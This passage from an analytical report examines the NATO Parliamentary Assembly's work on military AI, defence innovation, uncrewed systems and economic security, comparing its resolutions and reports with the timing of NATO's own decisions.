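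The Assembly can also help carry political pressure from one national parliament to another. Hobbs told the Canadian committee that perhaps 50 members of Congress attended its meetings on Capitol Hill. The Americans always brought up how the alliance shares costs, and told their visitors that American voters now knew they were paying more than their share. European delegates could take this warning home to their own budget debates. Its effect would be very hard to measure, since governments have many reasons to raise or cut defence spending.

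### Agreement with NATO's decisions

The Assembly compares the outcome of each NATO summit with its own recommendations. Its paper on the 2024 Washington summit, which it published for information and not as its official view, describes the decisions as "generally in line with Assembly recommendations". The Assembly had used the same phrase about the Vilnius summit a year earlier, despite its disappointment over democratic values.

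Some of the matches in the 2024 paper are fairly specific. That spring the Assembly had asked for a NATO mission to co-ordinate the allies' help for Ukraine. At the summit, the leaders set up a new command to do this, with almost 700 people expected to take part, but did not call it a mission. The Assembly had also wanted the leaders to describe Ukraine's path to membership as irreversible, and they used that word.

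Other matches, on China, climate change and relations with NATO's southern neighbours, are much looser. The paper says only that the summit's language on these subjects agrees with the Assembly's recent reports and resolutions, without identifying a particular text or request.

Even a close match does not show that the Assembly influenced the decision. It adopted its two declarations at its spring session, shortly before the July summit, when governments would already have been preparing for it. One declaration called for a joint centre with Ukraine for analysis, training and education. The leaders then adopted "further measures" to establish the centre, which suggests that the project was already under way. Delegates also come from many of the same parties as ministers and hear regularly from NATO officials, so the Assembly and the allied governments would probably agree on most things even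 if ministers did not read its recommendations.

Requests that governments are reluctant to grant are a better test of the Assembly's influence. The clearest example is the democracy centre, which the Assembly pressed for in resolutions, in meetings and at a summit. After five years it still had not persuaded the allies. The Assembly may have more effect on wording, especially where governments are undecided. The word "irreversible" is a plausible example, but only the negotiating records could show whether any government took it from the Assembly.

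## The Assembly's work on technology and defence innovation

Since 2019 NATO has adopted two artificial intelligence (AI) strategies and set up a start-up programme and a venture capital fund. The Assembly was writing about the same subjects during those years, and comparing the dates shows which ideas its members raised before NATO acted and which they took up afterwards.

### The committees that deal with technology

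The Science and Technology Committee does most of the Assembly's work on technology and defence innovation. Its members study technologies, explain to other legislators what they could mean for defence, and recommend how governments and parliaments should respond. The committee is separate from NATO's own science bodies and runs no laboratories.

The Assembly's annual report for 2024 describes three of the committee's studies. Sven Clement of Luxembourg wrote about military AI, and Njáll Trausti Friðbertsson of Iceland about semiconductors and the rivalry with China. Joe Weingarten of Germany covered synthetic biology, the redesign of living things for practical purposes. He thought it could give armed forces new materials, sensors and medical treatments, but warned that someone could also use it to recreate or modify pathogens. He still concluded that there was "no time to lose in accelerating"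 the field.

The Economics and Security Committee covers the trade and industrial aspects of technology. In the same year its British rapporteur, Harriett Baldwin, reported on dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military applications. She wanted the allies to co-ordinate their export controls and protect their intellectual property from Russia and China. Friðbertsson addressed a similar subject when he asked the allies to examine how far they depended on China for semiconductors, though he favoured continued dealings with China where this served their interests. A third report, by the American congressman Neal Dunn for one of the economics sub-committees, also urged governments to depend less on China in certain strategic sectors.

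### NATO's AI strategies and innovation bodies

NATO's defence ministers adopted the alliance's first AI strategy in October 2021. In the published summary, NATO sets out six principles for the responsible use of AI in defence:

- lawfulness: AI must comply with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law where these apply
- responsibility and accountability: people must use appropriate judgement, and responsibility must clearly lie with a human
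- explainability and traceability: people must be able to understand and review a system to an appropriate degree
- reliability: each system must have a well-defined use, and tests must cover that use throughout the system's life
- governability: people must be able to detect unintended behaviour and disengage or switch off the system
- bias mitigation: developers must try to reduce unintended bias in systems and data

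The principles apply to every kind of AI, from office software to weapons. They leave a lot to each government's judgement, because the summary does not define how much understanding or human involvement is "appropriate". It does not mention autonomous or nuclear weapons. NATO calls the principles a baseline and notes that some allies already had their own.

The revised strategy of July 2024 keeps all six. It responds mainly to the arrival of generative AI, which produces text, computer code, images and sound. NATO considers it vital to start using such technology "as soon as possible" where applicable, but the revision describes the safety concerns as significant, particularly for military use. It also lists disinformation during elections, AI's energy use and a possible shortage of good training data as concerns. It plans an alliance-wide system for testing AI and calls for measurable steps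 through the NATO Defence Planning Process, in which the allies agree on the forces and equipment that each should provide.

NATO's Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA) supports firms that develop technology with defence uses, and has a network of affiliated test centres. The NATO Innovation Fund, a venture capital fund backed by participating NATO countries, invests in start-ups. Under the revised strategy, both are meant to help NATO obtain AI from the private sector and to encourage firms to follow the six principles. NATO's Data and AI Review Board works on putting the principles into practice.

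### Resolution 495 on military AI

Clement's report led to Resolution 495, "Harnessing opportunities of the responsible use of artificial intelligence in the military domain" (NATO Parliamentary Assembly, 2024), which the Assembly adopted in November 2024 at its session in Montréal. According to the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *NATO Assembly*, 260 legislators from member and partner countries attended the session. Resolution 495 was one of five resolutions that year, and another, Resolution 493, also dealt with technology.

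Clement argued that armed forces would not reverse their adoption of AI, so the allies should discuss how to keep its use ethical and legal "whilst reaping military rewards" (NATO Parliamentary Assembly). The resolution also supports both adopting AI and restraining its use.

A resolution begins with a preamble, in which the Assembly gives its views and reasons, and ends with its requests. In the preamble to Resolution 495, the Assembly reaffirms the need for human control over any use of nuclear weapons and for a convention on AI in lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a further human decision. The published summaries of NATO's two AI strategies mention neither subject.

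The Assembly then makes ten requests to governments and parliaments, but it does not explicitly request the convention or human control over nuclear weapons. A government could therefore oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons and still claim to have done everything the Assembly asked. The allies disagree about whether such a treaty is needed, and a general statement can win a majority more easily than a request that some delegates' own governments would refuse. That may explain why the requests omit these points, although the committee could also have thought that NATO was the wrong place to negotiate a treaty.

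One of the ten requests is much more practical. The Assembly urges the allies to "continue developing and enforcing joint operational and tactical standards", and lists three obstacles to using AI together:

- Misaligned data: two armies may record or label the same things differently, so a system trained on one army's data may perform badly on the other's.
- Data sovereignty: a country may want to keep legal control over its military data, or be unable to share it.
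- Gaps in system integration: equipment from different countries may simply not connect.

These are real problems for an alliance of 32 countries, but they concern whether AI will work rather than what it should be allowed to do. The request is also easy to satisfy because it uses the word "continue", and NATO's revised strategy, published four months earlier, already aimed for "growing interoperability between all AI systems".

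### Competition with China: Resolutions 493 and 500

Resolution 493, "Galvanising technological advance to support Allied prosperity and security", came from the Economics and Security Committee. It describes technological superiority as "paramount" in the competition between democratic allies and autocratic powers, and calls for closer work with like-minded countries in the Indo-Pacific. It addresses the danger that rivals will overtake the allies or acquire their technology, whereas the preamble to Resolution 495 addresses possible dangers from the allies' own systems.

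The Assembly returned to economic issues in October 2025 with Resolution 500. It asked governments to draw private capital into the defence sector, remove barriers to defence trade between allies and make full use of export controls, with criminal penalties for violations. It also proposed creating a NATO partnership on essential raw materials and reinstating a NATO committee on economic security.

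Some of these requests depend on each other. If military technology moves more freely among 32 countries, a rival can look for the one with the weakest controls. Freer trade within the alliance is therefore safer if all the allies enforce their export rules about equally well, but enforcement is up to national authorities and courts.

### Resolution 503 on uncrewed warfare

At the Ljubljana session, the Science and Technology Committee adopted a report on uncrewed systems (NATO Parliamentary Assembly, 2025), and the plenary adopted Resolution 503 on the same subject. The resolution covers uncrewed vehicles in the air, on land and at sea, and the war in Ukraine has clearly shaped it.

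According to the preamble, large numbers of drones can act as "a form of financial and industrial denial-of-service attack", because the attacker's drones cost much less than the interceptors that shoot them down. The term comes from computing, where attackers flood a server with requests until it can no longer serve anyone. A defender might shoot down every drone and still run out of missiles if it uses them faster than its factories can replace them.

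In the resolution, the NATO Parliamentary Assembly praises Ukraine for responding to this sort of war by letting soldiers order equipment through an online marketplace, which moves purchasing decisions closer to the front. The Assembly also supports the NATO Innovation Fund's investments in makers of drones and uncrewed boats, and DIANA's decision to focus on autonomy and uncrewed systems in 2026.

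Most of its eight requests concern speed and compatibility. The Assembly wants the allies to include uncrewed systems in all their exercises, set joint standards for using them with older equipment, and ensure that these systems can share airspace with civilian aircraft in peacetime. It also wants national purchases to fit the NATO Defence Planning Process. In its most detailed request, the Assembly calls for structures that can keep up with rapid changes on the battlefield, where one side finds a countermeasure and the other soon finds a way around it. It wants soldiers to be able to talk directly to developers, and armies to place 3D printers near the front to make parts.

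The resolution is less specific on legal matters. In the preamble, the Assembly warns that the rush to deploy should not lead armed forces to overlook international law or binding rules of engagement. In two requests, it asks governments to keep ethical and legal challenges in mind, including civilian oversight, and to let governance "keep pace with technical developments". Neither request proposes a rule. The resolution does not use the term "artificial intelligence", and it does not repeat the previous year's call for a convention on autonomous weapons or its language on nuclear weapons.

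NATO's reliability principle requires tests throughout a system's life, but a drone whose software changes every few weeks may have changed again before the tests are finished. If governance does not keep pace with these updates, someone has to decide whether the new version can go to the front anyway. The resolution contains no guidance for commanders and ministers on that decision.

In Ljubljana the Latvian members stressed the need for a "drone wall", a proposed line of defences against drones, according to the Saeima's *Latvian delegation to the NATO PA highlights drone wall and more funding* (2025). Resolution 503 does not mention the proposal. Part of the resolution's wording seems to come from Resolution 495, since both ask for "joint operational and tactical standards" to strengthen collective defence and address "future interoperability challenges".

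### The reports of 2026 and the Berlin session

The committee planned three more reports for 2026, each addressing a problem from the earlier resolutions. The NATO Parliamentary Assembly summarised the reports while work on them was at an early stage.

Thórdís Kolbrún Reykfjörd Gylfadóttir of Iceland worked on research security, which means keeping valuable research from reaching rivals. She started from the view that China has become a decisive supporter of Russia's war, so knowledge that reaches China from an allied university may also help Russia. She also had to consider academic freedom and scientific diplomacy, because research usually benefits from open contacts. Research security is mainly a national responsibility, but according to the summary, the alliance is "only as strongly protected as its weakest link". The report was to propose measures that legislators could take at home.

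Žan Mahnič of Slovenia chose to report on directed energy weapons, which damage a target with a laser or another concentrated beam instead of a missile. Cheap drones have made it "cheap to attack and expensive to defend", and these weapons are attractive because they might reverse that if each shot costs little. Mahnič planned to pay particular attention to allies that may not be developing them. The summary describes the report as a "knowledge base" for parliaments, a modest aim that suits the committee's position, because a clear explanation can help legislators vote on an unfamiliar weapon even if NATO ignores the report.

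Clement, who had written the 2024 report on military AI, turned to the financing of defence start-ups in the "valley of death", the period between a working prototype and a long-term government contract. A young firm has to pay its engineers during that time without steady sales, and it may run out of money even if its product works. Clement intended to look at both private capital and how governments buy equipment, so the report overlaps with the work of the Economics and Security Committee.

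The committee was due to adopt the finished reports at the Berlin session in November 2026. What the Assembly decided on technology there is not yet clear. УНН's *У Берліні розпочалася сесія ПА НАТО* (2026), a Ukrainian news agency's report from the opening, lists air defence, defence budgets, infrastructure and support for Ukraine as discussion topics. Euronews describes a conference centred on the war and Europe's ability to defend itself. Neither report mentions a technology resolution.

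NATO Secretary General Mark Rutte spoke mainly about money and production. According to The Brussels Times' *Rutte stresses NATO progress in Parliamentary Assembly speech* (2026), he told members that "the power of the purse is the purview of parliaments". This is directly relevant to Clement's subject because the Assembly can recommend that governments buy from start-ups, but the money has to come through national budgets.

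### The missing replies

The Secretary General's replies to Resolutions 493, 495 and 503 do not appear to be public. The Danish parliament's list of Assembly papers is a likely place to find the replies to the first two, but it ends in January 2025. Stoltenberg took about four months to answer the 2019 texts, so a reply to the Montréal resolutions would probably have come in spring 2025, after the list ends.

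This matters most for Resolution 495. If the pattern of 2020 held, the Secretary General would probably have answered its practical requests by listing work already under way. It would be more useful to know whether he mentioned a convention on autonomous weapons, because NATO's published AI strategies do not mention one. But he could easily have left it out, since the Assembly raised it only in the preamble.

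### Whether the Assembly acted before NATO

Without the replies, the dates offer the best available test.

| Subject | The Assembly | NATO | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI | Committee report, 2019 | First AI strategy, October 2021 | The Assembly |
| Revision of the AI strategy | Resolution 495, November 2024 | Revised strategy, July 2024 | NATO |
| Faster development and testing | Resolution 503, October 2025 | Innovation Ranges, June 2025 | NATO |
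| Private finance for defence | Resolution 500, October 2025 | Call for action, July 2026 | The Assembly |
| New defence suppliers | Clement's report, due November 2026 | Rapid Adoption Action Plan, June 2025 | NATO |

The 2019 report on AI looks like the best case for the Assembly's influence, since it came two years before NATO's AI strategy. The report's rapporteur, Matej Tonin of Slovenia, became his country's defence minister in 2020 and still held the post when NATO's defence ministers approved the strategy. His work on the report could plausibly have influenced the strategy through him, although one minister among 30 could not have settled the text alone.

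NATO seems to have taken much of the content of its AI principles from the United States, its largest member, though the Assembly may have helped to put AI on the agenda. NATO says it based the principles on "Allied approaches" and on work in international forums. The US Department of Defense had already adopted its own AI principles in February 2020, and they also required systems to be traceable, reliable and governable.

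The Assembly followed NATO on the revised AI strategy, endorsing it in Resolution 495 after the allies had agreed on it. Legislators could still cite the endorsement in their national parliaments when asking whether the armed forces apply the six principles.

Resolution 503 also came after some of the measures it resembles. In June 2025 six allies announced the first NATO Innovation Ranges, where armed forces and NATO can test new products in realistic conditions. NATO described the ranges as a key part of its Rapid Adoption Action Plan, which aims to bring new technology into use faster and to buy from firms outside the traditional defence industry. Four months later the Assembly asked for structures to support rapid innovation. Its requests for direct contact between soldiers and developers, and for 3D printers near the front, were more specific than NATO's description of the ranges, so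 the resolution may have added detail to an existing policy.

The Assembly made its request on private finance in October 2025, nine months before NATO's call for action in July 2026. NATO's call asked governments to improve financing at home, and banks and investors to put more capital into defence. NATO said the institutions represented at the event had already mobilised $217 billion. The idea was hardly new when the Assembly made its request. Resolution 503, adopted the same day, noted that the NATO Innovation Fund was already investing in start-ups.

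Clement's report on financing risked arriving after NATO had set its policies. In June 2026 two NATO agencies held their first forum on buying innovative products. *Allied procurement leaders convene at the inaugural NATO Allied Innovation Procurement Forum* (NCIA, 2026) calls the event a milestone in carrying out the Rapid Adoption Action Plan. In July NATO published plans to help new suppliers produce at scale, noting that these firms often develop products before they have a contract. A separate NATO strategy for co-operation with industry set objectives for the next three years. Clement's recommendations could still affect how governments carry out these policies, and the industry strategy provides for a review at the end of that period.

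NATO's own officials also press for speed. AFCEA, a defence technology association, reported that a speaker in Brussels in June 2026 said NATO was adopting AI "faster than many assume, but not yet fast enough". The Assembly's calls for faster adoption therefore support what many people in NATO already want. A request for a treaty on autonomous weapons would have tested its influence more, but Resolution 495 did not include one.
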